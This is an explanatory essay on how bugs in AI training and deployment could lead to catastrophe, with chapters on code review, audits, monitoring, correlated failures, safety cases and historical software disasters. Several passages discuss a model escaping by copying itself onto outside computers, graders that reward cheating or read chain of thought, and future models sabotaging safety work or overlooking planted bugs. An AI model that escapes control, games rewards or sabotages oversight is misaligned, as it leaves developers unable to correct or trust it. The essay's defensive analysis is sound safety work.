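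A breach alone falls far short of a global catastrophe. The model would have to reach systems whose failure could cause harm on that scale, such as those controlling many power grids, and do lasting damage before anyone cut it off. Or it would have to copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control and continue from there. Both are much harder than entering one organisation's network. An intrusion also leaves traces on other people's machines, so outsiders may discover it even if the developer doesn't.

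### Which bugs preserve capability and which are hardest to notice

Broken safeguards and open test environments preserve all of a model's capability because they don't change the model. A grader that rewards cheating usually preserves most of it, since the model still has to understand its task well enough to find the loophole. Reversed objectives are the least reliable. They worked in the drug-design model and, for a while, in o3-mini. But in the mathematics experiments, the Qwen model's scores rose even when it was rewarded for wrong answers, and models from other families changed little or got worse.

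A disabled safeguard is probably the hardest of these faults to notice, because it gives the same reading as it would if the model were safe. A grader with a loophole is the next hardest. The reward rises whether the model is learning to cheat or getting better at the task, so a developer would have to read the model's work to tell the difference. A reversed objective is usually obvious to anyone who reads the output.

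The faults that are hardest to notice therefore tend to do the least harm by themselves. The exception is a bug that both gives a model a harmful habit and hides it. Suppose the grader and the safety test each have a 1% chance of a serious fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that both programs have one is 1 in 10,000. If both use the same code to decide whether an answer is acceptable, and the only serious faults are in that code, the chance is 1 in 100. Developers may share the code simply to avoid writing it twice.

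## How much review, testing and monitoring catch

A bug that reaches a finished AI system has usually got past several checks. Colleagues have reviewed and tested the code, and somebody may have audited a sample of its output or monitored the model during training. How much these checks catch determines whether a bug survives review and testing and whether its effects go unnoticed afterwards, which are two of the five steps from bug to catastrophe.

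### What a removal rate measures

The usual measure for review and testing is the defect removal rate:

removal rate = bugs the check found / (bugs the check found + bugs found later)

If reviewers find 60 bugs in a program and testers and users later find 40 more, the calculated removal rate for review is 60%. The true rate is usually lower, because the calculation leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. When an AI model found the 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, the calculated rate for every earlier check on that code fell slightly. The overestimate is probably largest for silent bugs.

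Eight of the 16 most serious errors in the Space Shuttle's software remained in code that flew, so even months of unusually thorough checking between release and flight apparently removed only about half. The developers' own reviews and tests had already missed these errors. Each check tends to remove the bugs that are easiest to find, so those left for the next check are harder to catch.

A removal rate is also an average over many kinds of bug. A reviewer can see from the code alone that a variable never receives a value. But they can't tell that a reward has the wrong sign unless they work out what the sign should be, or that passing a model's chain of thought to a grader is a bug unless they know the company doesn't want this. A team could therefore remove nearly all ordinary mistakes and still miss most of the bugs that could cause a catastrophe.

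### What a proof covers

Formal verification can do better than review. A developer writes a specification, a mathematical description of what the program must do and what it may assume about its surroundings. Software called a verifier then checks a proof that the code meets the specification. If everything the proof relies on is right, the code has none of the bugs that the specification rules out.

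Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers, each with a machine-checked proof. They found 16 bugs in more than eight months of searching. None was in the protocols, the rules the computers use to agree with each other, which the proofs covered. Protocols are notoriously hard to program, and mature systems without proofs had many protocol bugs.

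All 16 bugs were in places where the proof depended on something unproved. Eleven were in the thin layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, and nine of those made servers crash or hang. In one system, the code assumed that a client's request would always arrive in one piece.

Two more bugs were in the specifications. One specification didn't require a server to ignore duplicate requests. The server did ignore them, but when the researchers changed seven lines to disable this, it still passed verification. The server's developers replied that they had known about the omission and had never meant to guarantee that behaviour.

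The other three bugs were in the verification tools. One of them made the tool report that any program was correct, even one that asserted something false, when the part of the tool that does the proving crashed. That part did crash in the version the researchers downloaded, because of an incompatible library. A developer would have seen a success message and a finished program. A safety test that passes every model has the same kind of fault.

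The study covers only three prototypes, and the researchers can't know what they missed. But the faulty parts typically had a few hundred lines of code, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines, so testing them takes little work. A toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built to test these parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

For AI training, the specification is the main obstacle. Nobody knows how to write "the model is honest" as a mathematical statement, so no proof can show that a reward function rewards honesty. Some narrower requirements can be stated precisely enough, such as that the scoring code never receives the chain of thought. A proof of that could have prevented the errors at Anthropic and OpenAI, provided it covered every training environment and the software that passes text between them.

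### Audits by random sample

An auditor can also ignore the code and read what it produces. Suppose a share p of training episodes has a visible fault, and the auditor reads n episodes chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them is faulty is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the three disclosed cases in which a model's reasoning reached the reward. The last row uses the upper limit Anthropic gave.

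| Case | Share affected | Chance that 100 samples include a faulty one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, smaller error | 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

Someone reading episodes for an afternoon would almost certainly have found an example of the largest error, but almost any manual audit would have missed the smallest. A clean result is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because if 3% of episodes were faulty, a random sample of 100 would still miss them all about 5% of the time.

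The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises the fault. If they recognise it in only one faulty episode in ten, the chance of catching the 8% error with 100 samples falls to 55%. Reading more samples makes up for an auditor who sometimes overlooks the fault, but it doesn't help if the auditor doesn't know it is a fault. Redwood Research proposed reading 100 samples on the condition that somebody had clearly told the auditor to look for exposed reasoning, and suspected that miscommunication might have been part of the problem at Anthropic.

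An audit may come too late for one model and still protect the next, because a company may not have a representative sample of its environments before the first training run. Redwood thought a few hours of work would have revealed the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, perhaps early enough to prevent it in Mythos Preview.

Auditors can improve their chances of catching rare faults by sampling more heavily where a fault would do the most damage. Redwood suggests the end of training, where the smaller error was concentrated. If every faulty episode had been in the last 1% of the run, 1% of the episodes there would have been faulty, compared with 0.01% across the whole run, and 100 samples from that part would have had a 63% chance of including at least one.

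### Changing one input at a time

A program can do some of this work without anyone having to recognise the error. Redwood proposes taking random episodes, altering only the chain of thought, and running the reward function again. If the reward changes, the function is using the chain of thought. Some graders give slightly different scores to the same text, so the developer first has to measure that variation and then look for larger differences. A program could check 30,000 episodes this way, and so could detect even the 0.01% error.

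Testing a grader by editing a model's reasoning can miss an effect that the developer doesn't already suspect. If the grader lowers the score only when the model mentions wanting power, almost every other edit will leave the score unchanged. The developer would have to insert such a mention to see the effect.

The same idea works for things that should affect the reward. If a developer replaces a right answer with a wrong one, the reward should fall. In the 2019 GPT-2 run, anyone who compared the rewards for a cheerful continuation and an explicit one would have seen at once that the order was reversed. This check is probably the easiest defence against a flipped sign, and it doesn't require anyone to read the code.

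Fonseca and colleagues tested verifiers with a tool that deliberately damages a program and then checks whether the verifier reports an error. Developers could check a safety test the same way by occasionally running it on a model they have trained to fail, since a pass would show that the test is broken.

### Monitoring and staged release

Monitoring is meant to detect failures rather than the bugs that cause them. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the system. Small classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and refer suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For likely violations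 of critical security boundaries, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

These figures measure speed and cost, not the share of failures the system catches. That share depends partly on what the system looks for, which includes unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards. A monitor with the same list would not have stopped the 2019 run, because the list doesn't include explicit text.

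In a staged release, a company gives a system to a few users first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring from what it had learned, and restored limited access.

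A trial is more likely to reveal a fault that shows often. Suppose a trial covers 100,000 uses. A bug that causes a visible failure once in 10,000 uses will almost certainly appear, and will cause about ten failures during the trial. A bug that causes a failure once in ten million uses has a 1% chance of appearing, and if the system is then used a billion times, it will cause about a hundred failures. A trial also can't reveal a fault that needs more access than the early users have. A company gets no warning if it updates every customer at once, as the security firm CrowdStrike did with a faulty file in 2024.

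Monitoring and staged release work best on faults that appear early enough for someone to intervene and whose first effects are small and local. They offer little protection against a fault whose first visible effect is a catastrophe.

OpenAI now combines several of these measures. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from isolated research to internal use, and another before release. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It argues that if one layer fails, others may still prevent the harm or raise an alarm. The layers add less protection if they fail for the same reasons.

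### Why programs fail together

If three safeguards each miss 10% of bugs, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that only 0.1% get past all three. The correct calculation is

P(all three miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did) × P(third misses, given that both did)

The two agree only if a bug that got past one safeguard is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

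In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer wins. Engineers once hoped that the versions would fail independently. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed too much. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

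Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program to decide from radar data whether an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They worked from one carefully checked specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests, which they considered equivalent to about twenty years of use, and compared the results with those of a program that had already survived several million tests.

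The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were very reliable. Of these, 23 gave the right results more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 such tests would be expected if the versions failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight versions failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though their result was far beyond that threshold.

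Their counts also show how much redundancy still helps. The average version failed about 700 of the million tests. For every possible group of three versions, a test counts as failed when at least two of the three fail it.

| | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One version, on average | 702 |
| Three versions with a majority vote, if failures were independent | about 1 |
| Three versions with a majority vote, from the observed failures | 37 |

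Voting would have made the system about 19 times more reliable. That is a large gain, but someone who assumed that failures were independent would have expected a gain of more than 600 times.

The versions failed together because their programmers had made similar mistakes. Four versions compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can give wrong answers when a computer rounds its numbers. Several programmers forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a line. The specification caused neither mistake. Using programmers from different universities didn't prevent similar mistakes, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

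About half of the 45 faults involved more than one version. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove the unusual mistakes first and leave the ones that many people make. If so, the bugs that survive a company's first check are disproportionately ones that its second check will also miss.

The experiment was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some supporters of N-version programming had misdescribed their work. They had claimed only that the method's reliability might be lower than the theory of independent failures predicted, not that the method was useless. Their experiment used one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli go further,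 arguing that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

Common-cause failures can come from things other than coding mistakes. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate. At an AI company, the people who wrote and reviewed an environment might misunderstand company policy in the same way.

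Designers of critical hardware look for causes that could make several safeguards fail together and change the design to remove them. Knight and Leveson thought software might need something similar. A developer can start by choosing checks that work in different ways. A second reviewer may share the first one's misunderstanding, but the result of a program that changes the chain of thought and recalculates the reward doesn't depend on what the reviewers believe.

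### When AI models write and review the code

Language models now write and review much of the code that people used to write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company whose management had told developers to double their output with AI. About 90% of the company's pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program, eventually came from AI. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

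The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The total number of changes more than tripled and the share that no person reviewed almost tripled, so the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, if the totals and the shares start from the same period.

The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approvals without comment roughly doubled. Such an approval may mean that the code was fine or that nobody looked closely.

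Open-source AI research code shows a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter on GitHub. By the end of the period, 17% of changes had traces of AI authorship. The median gap in human review between these changes and the rest was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among the contributors the study calls fleet operators, the share of changes that somebody else reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Comments per line of code declined for human-written changes as well.

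*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on interviews with 24 developers who have a heavy review load, describes a split among developers. Some see human review as the bottleneck, while others want people accountable at every step. StrongDM, a software company, takes the first view. Its instructions to its AI agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans." A heavy review load can also lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews, according to the study.

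AI reviewers plausibly lower the total risk, since they don't get tired and can read every change. The 271 security bugs that Firefox's developers fixed in one release with the help of Claude Mythos Preview had all got past human reviewers, so models can find at least some of what people miss. At the company with the doubled target, the number of changes per developer rose to 1.8 times its earlier level, while the number later reversed rose to 1.4 times, so reversals per change fell by about a fifth. This is only indirect evidence about quality, because developers reverse a change only after noticing a problem. The AI-written changes that people did review received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance, so people looked harder at them or found more wrong with them.

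Now that code is cheaper to write, interest in N-version programming has also revived. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) says that cost had been a major obstacle and that people have begun experimenting with using language models to write many versions of one program. How well this works will depend on how different the versions are. When students at two universities wrote the versions, their shared misconceptions removed most of the expected benefit, and copies of one model may well have more misconceptions in common.

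One argument that AI reviewers raise the risk is that they may repeat the author's mistakes. If a model misunderstands what a reward function is for when it writes the code, it will probably misunderstand it again when it reviews the code. People make different mistakes, but they now see a smaller share of the changes. Redwood is also concerned about models' motives. In its view, current models mainly try to do well in ways that training might check, so they seem likely to overlook a problem such as exposed reasoning, and a future model might sabotage safety work on purpose. Such a model could hardly serve as an independent check on a bug it had planted.

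Volume works against the reviewers as well. The number of bugs that get through is

changes × bugs per change × share of bugs missed

If developers make 3.1 times as many changes with the same number of bugs in each, reviewers would have to cut the share of bugs they miss to less than a third of what it was to keep the total from rising. AI review might achieve that for ordinary mistakes like those Firefox's developers fixed, but this seems much less likely for mistakes about what the code is supposed to do. A bug would have to get past every check to cause a catastrophe, so the kinds of bugs that all the checks tend to miss probably matter more for this estimate than the average share missed. Companies could let fewer of these bugs through by using a model from another developer as the reviewer and by having people continue to review the small amount of code that computes rewards and runs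 safety tests.

### Safety cases for training runs

Operators in aviation and nuclear power have to argue that their safeguards are enough, not just list them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes applying the idea earlier, during training, and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

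The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes proposed guidelines, several of which directly address the bugs in this section. AI agents and people would review training data, graders would penalise models for exploiting flaws in their tests, and automated graders would not be allowed to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Developers would also keep unalterable records of what agents did. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to bugs in the deployment of a finished model.

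Other measures guard against a whole team sharing the same mistaken belief. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from outside the training team would write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case and separately estimates the risk, and the training team would have to respond. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would be among the reviewers, and any one of them could veto the run. If nobody answered a priority alert in time, training would pause automatically. The automatic pause would have helped in 2019, when everyone was asleep, but only if something had raised an alert.

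A veto helps only if somebody has noticed the danger. A safety case relies on test results and monitoring reports, so if a bug has made those wrong, a careful argument can still reach a false conclusion. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the plan would be enough but thought carrying it out in full would be a very large improvement.

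By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company's leaders have since proposed extending the principle to every developer, which would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross a set capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would focus on how well people can monitor the models. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the requirement.

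Outsiders have also begun to check some of OpenAI's claims. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. Depending on what an assessment needs, they can see source code, training data and monitoring systems. Outsiders need this kind of access to find a bug that the company's own staff have missed. Apollo will examine, among other claims, the claim that a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt at subversion. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

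## How often software failures have become disasters

Software that runs aircraft, missile batteries, power grids and hospital machines has gone into use with serious bugs that every check missed. Official inquiries reconstructed several of the resulting failures minute by minute, so these failures are better evidence than anything in AI of what happens once such a bug is in use. The deadliest killed hundreds of people. None came close to causing a global catastrophe, although false missile warnings during the Cold War conceivably could have led to one.

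### The same bug in two machines

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six people massive overdoses of radiation. An older model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks that kept the beam off when something was wrong. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left some of these protections out of the new model and relied on software instead.

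On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a coding error made it miss changes entered during most of that time. One part of the program positioned the turntable for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays, and apparently nothing checked that the two matched.

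The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals didn't explain, and a dose far below the one she had requested. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to continue and it fired again. The patient was already trying to get up, but she couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggested he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180, and he died five months after the accident.

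AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, couldn't reproduce the error and reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same quick correction, and another patient received an overdose that killed him within three weeks. The hospital's physicist then practised the sequence with her until he could produce the error at will. It appeared only when somebody edited quickly. The hospital had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident, and Leveson and Turner note that the operator had become faster with practice. The bug may not have appeared earlier partly because operators were typing too slowly to trigger it.

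The Therac-20 contained the same bug as the Therac-25. At a training centre in Chicago, it sometimes blew fuses three times a week when new students were using the machine, but nobody was hurt because independent circuits kept the beam off. Comparing the two machines is the closest this history comes to a controlled experiment, and it suggests that a safeguard outside the software kept the bug from killing patients. Such safeguards may have become less independent since. Leveson observed in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

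Fixing one bug did not make the Therac-25 safe. In January 1987, a patient in Yakima, Washington, may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. The program checked the turntable's position only when a certain variable was not zero. It added one to that variable on each pass, but the variable could hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button during one of those passes.

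### Two computers with the same fault

The European rocket Ariane 5 had a backup for the unit that measured its position and movement, but both ran the same software. On the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996, the two units failed within about 0.05 seconds of each other.

According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One function that helped align the unit before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This had been useful on Ariane 4 if a countdown stopped at the last moment, but it served no purpose on Ariane 5. The function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format with a fixed upper limit. The number never exceeded that limit on Ariane 4 flights, but it did on Ariane 5, which built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

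The backup unit shut down first, then the active unit. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and the rocket broke up 39 seconds into the flight sequence.

The engineers had looked for this kind of error and identified seven variables that might exceed their limits. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed these three would stay within a safe range. Several partners agreed to this. Ground tests then used a simulation of the unit's output rather than the unit itself. The Board thought that testing with the real unit could have exposed the problem.

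This case is borderline under the narrow definition of a bug, since the programmers knew the conversion was unprotected and deliberately left it that way. The Board blamed "specification and design errors". It also criticised the habit of planning only for random hardware faults, for which an identical backup is a sensible defence. The specification required a unit to shut down after an error like the failed conversion, so a design mistake shut down two units whose hardware was working.

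### Warnings that people had before the harm

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a mistake in installing new software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the mistake back nine years.

Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the part that counted how many shares had been traded, so Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change. In 2012 it wrote new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth.

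From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, which led to trades in 397 million shares. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening, but the monitoring program couldn't stop trading. While looking for the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and the old code on those servers began multiplying orders too. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders and lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute.

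At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, the US Army knew about a similar weakness two weeks before it killed anyone. A Patriot battery tracked incoming missiles by predicting where each would appear next. Its computer kept time in tenths of a second and lost a little precision when it converted the count for use in calculations. The error grew by about a millionth of a second for every second the computer ran. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), written by auditors who work for the US Congress, gives the resulting shift in the area that the radar searched:

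| Hours of continuous running | Clock error in seconds | Shift in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, a software error in the Patriot missile system would shift its search area so far that the target fell outside it. On 11 February 1991 the Army received Israeli data showing the shift after eight hours. It wrote a correction within days but didn't calculate when the system would stop working. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" but didn't specify how long. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have removed the accumulated error. On 25 February a Patriot battery that had run for over 100 hours failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed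 for Patriot Failure* adds that the attack wounded 97 people.

These cases weaken the assumption that a failure is safe once somebody notices it. The Army had the right information and a correction that took only a minute, but the people running the battery didn't know when to apply it. Knight's staff knew within minutes that something was wrong, but their first attempt to fix the problem made it worse. An estimate for AI therefore needs separate probabilities that people notice the failure and that they stop it in time.

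### Whether one bug was ever enough

The table adds other well-known failures. It includes some that don't meet the narrow definition of a bug, to show how often failures have other causes.

| Failure | Fault | Kind of mistake | Safeguards missing or failed | Harm | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US missile warning, 1979 | Exercise data appeared on live displays | Operating mistake | Poor separation of exercises from live warnings | None | Minutes |
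| US missile warnings, 1980 | A faulty chip corrupted the number of missiles reported | Hardware fault | No adequate check for corrupted messages | None | Minutes |
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | Satellite system mistook reflected sunlight for launches | Unforeseen condition | Automatic checks accepted the signal | None | Minutes |
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Program missed quick edits; a variable returned to zero | Coding errors | No independent hardware lock; manufacturer dismissed reports | Six overdoses, at least three deaths | About ten months from first overdose to first bug found |
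| Patriot, 1991 | Clock error grew with running time | Calculation suited only to short runs | No stated time limit; late correction | 28 killed, 97 wounded | Two weeks before the attack |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | A number exceeded its limit | Wrong design assumption | Identical backup; unrealistic tests | Rocket and payload lost | Too late to intervene |
| North American blackout, 2003 | Two processes changed the same data at once and disabled alarms | Coding error | Backup server failed; operators didn't isolate the problem | Up to 50 million people without power | Over an hour |
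| Knight Capital, 2012 | One server kept obsolete code | Installation mistake | No second check or automatic trading limit | Over $460 million lost | Minutes, but 45 minutes to stop |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Software pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor | Wrong requirement | No comparison with the other sensor; pilots not told | 346 killed in two crashes | Days after the first crash, but grounded only after the second |
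| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Program tried to read a value that wasn't there | Coding error | Faulty file passed a check and went to all customers at once | About 8.5 million computers crashed | About an hour |

If "caused by a single bug" means that nothing else contributed, no case qualifies. Leveson and Turner reached a similar conclusion about complex technology in general. They also considered the Therac-25 unusual because it involved coding errors, whereas most computer-related accidents they knew of came from wrong or incomplete requirements. The 737 MAX, the deadliest failure in the table, also came from faulty requirements, so a count of coding errors would leave it out. Its software met its specification, which allowed a single faulty sensor reading to trigger the software repeatedly.

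In several cases, a single bug came close to being sufficient to cause the failure while everything else worked as usual. The customers whose computers crashed in 2024 hadn't done anything unusual, the Tyler operator had only corrected a typing mistake, and Ariane 5 took off normally. Each system was already fragile in normal use because it depended on one piece of software with no independent safeguard. A single bug can therefore be enough, but mainly where designers have removed or never built a safeguard that would have stopped it.

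A software bug contributed to the 2003 blackout without triggering it. Alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stopped working because two processes could write to the same data within a window of milliseconds. The Register (2004) reports that engineers found the bug about eight weeks later, after slowing the program down to reproduce it. The main alarm server had failed, and its backup failed 13 minutes later, according to IT World Canada. Operators therefore didn't know that three high-voltage lines had gone out of service after touching trees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The blackout affected eight US states and Ontario, according to the Power System Outage Task Force's *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004).

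Investigators concluded that the bug was not to blame. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports their finding that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system near Cleveland. NERC, which oversees the grid's reliability, went further in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). It explicitly declined to count the failed alarm processor as a cause and attributed the blackout to decisions by people and organisations. That is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but a probability estimate depends on whether working alarms would have made the blackout less likely, and they almost certainly would have.

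Only the missile warnings involved weapons that could have killed people on a global scale, though the faults were no more sophisticated than the others in the table. These cases also differed from the others because people looked for independent evidence before acting. In 1979 and 1980, American officers compared the warnings with data from other sensors and found no attack. In 1983, the Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that an attack would begin with so few missiles and reported a false alarm. It's hard to know how close any of the warnings came to causing a war, since several more people would have had to make the wrong decision.

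### Failure rates and safety targets

To get a failure rate, we have to divide the number of failures by the number of hours, flights or treatments in which they could have happened, and a list of disasters doesn't include that second number.

The very low failure rates in safety standards are targets. Aviation regulators usually require any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The strictest level of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, allows between one dangerous failure in a billion hours and one in 100 million for equipment in continuous use. Engineers can support such figures for hardware with data on how parts wear out, but for software they mostly follow a demanding development process. The main aviation software standard, DO-178C, sets stricter requirements for functions whose failure would be more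 dangerous, but doesn't assign the software a failure rate. Butler and Finelli's objection to claims of extreme reliability applies to these targets too, because no practical amount of testing could confirm that software meets them.

The Therac-25 shows why a calculated failure rate shouldn't be treated as an achieved one. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, yet it gave a probability of 4 in a billion that the computer would select the wrong mode and 1 in 100 billion that it would select the wrong energy. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. In 1985 AECL changed some hardware and told users that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Staff at Yakima later cited this claim as one reason they hadn't suspected an overdose when a patient developed strange burns.

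The actual record was far worse. There were 11 machines, and the earliest started work in 1983. If all of them had run for 2,000 hours a year for four years, they would have accumulated 88,000 hours, and six overdoses would amount to

6 / 88,000 ≈ 7 per 100,000 hours

The true rate was probably higher, because some machines started operating later. AECL's analysis didn't state a clear unit for its probabilities, but no plausible unit would close a gap this large. At Tyler, two of somewhat more than 500 patients received an overdose, or about 1 in 250.

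Aviation has done much better, though the rate depends on which flights we count. Large airliners flew very roughly 50 million hours a year in the 2010s. If the two 737 MAX crashes were the only ones software caused that decade, the rate for all airliners was about 4 per billion hours. But the 737 MAX itself had flown only something over a million hours before regulators grounded it, so its rate was one or two crashes per million hours, several hundred times higher. The lower rate is relevant to a passenger choosing any flight in that decade, but the higher one is more relevant to someone about to fly on a new model with a new automatic control system.

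Even a failure rate that meets the strictest target adds up when many copies of a model are running. At one dangerous failure per billion hours, 10,000 copies running day and night would have about an 8% chance of at least one dangerous failure per year. A million copies would have almost nine a year, though a dangerous failure in this sense is still far from a catastrophe.

### Why the worst case so far is a poor guide

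In October 2011, Knight Capital lost nearly $7.5 million because it had mistakenly left test data in use. The company fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders, and SEC investigators later criticised it for reacting too narrowly. Ten months later it lost about 60 times as much, so the earlier loss had been a very poor guide to the worst possible one.

Losses are heavy-tailed when very large events, though rare, are common enough to account for much of the total. Wars and earthquakes are familiar examples. The usual model is a power law, in which the number of failures per year that kill more than x people is

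N(x) = N(100) × (x / 100)^(−α)

The exponent α determines how quickly frequency falls as events get larger. Failures that kill ten times as many people are a tenth as frequent if α is 1, and about a third as frequent if α is 0.5.

Suppose failures that kill more than 100 people happen once in ten years, so N(100) is 0.1. A billion is ten million times 100, so with an exponent of 1, failures that kill more than a billion people would happen at a rate of 0.1 divided by ten million, or 1 in 100 million per year. With an exponent of 0.5, we divide by the square root of ten million instead and get about 3 in 100,000 per year. This rate is over 3,000 times higher, although both calculations start from the same value of N(100).

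The exponent also determines which events cause the most deaths on average. With an exponent of 0.5, failures that kill between 100 and 1,000 people would cause an average of about 22 deaths a year. Those that kill between 100 million and a billion would cause an average of about 22,000, even though almost no year would have one. Someone watching for a few decades would see only the small events and would greatly underestimate the average.

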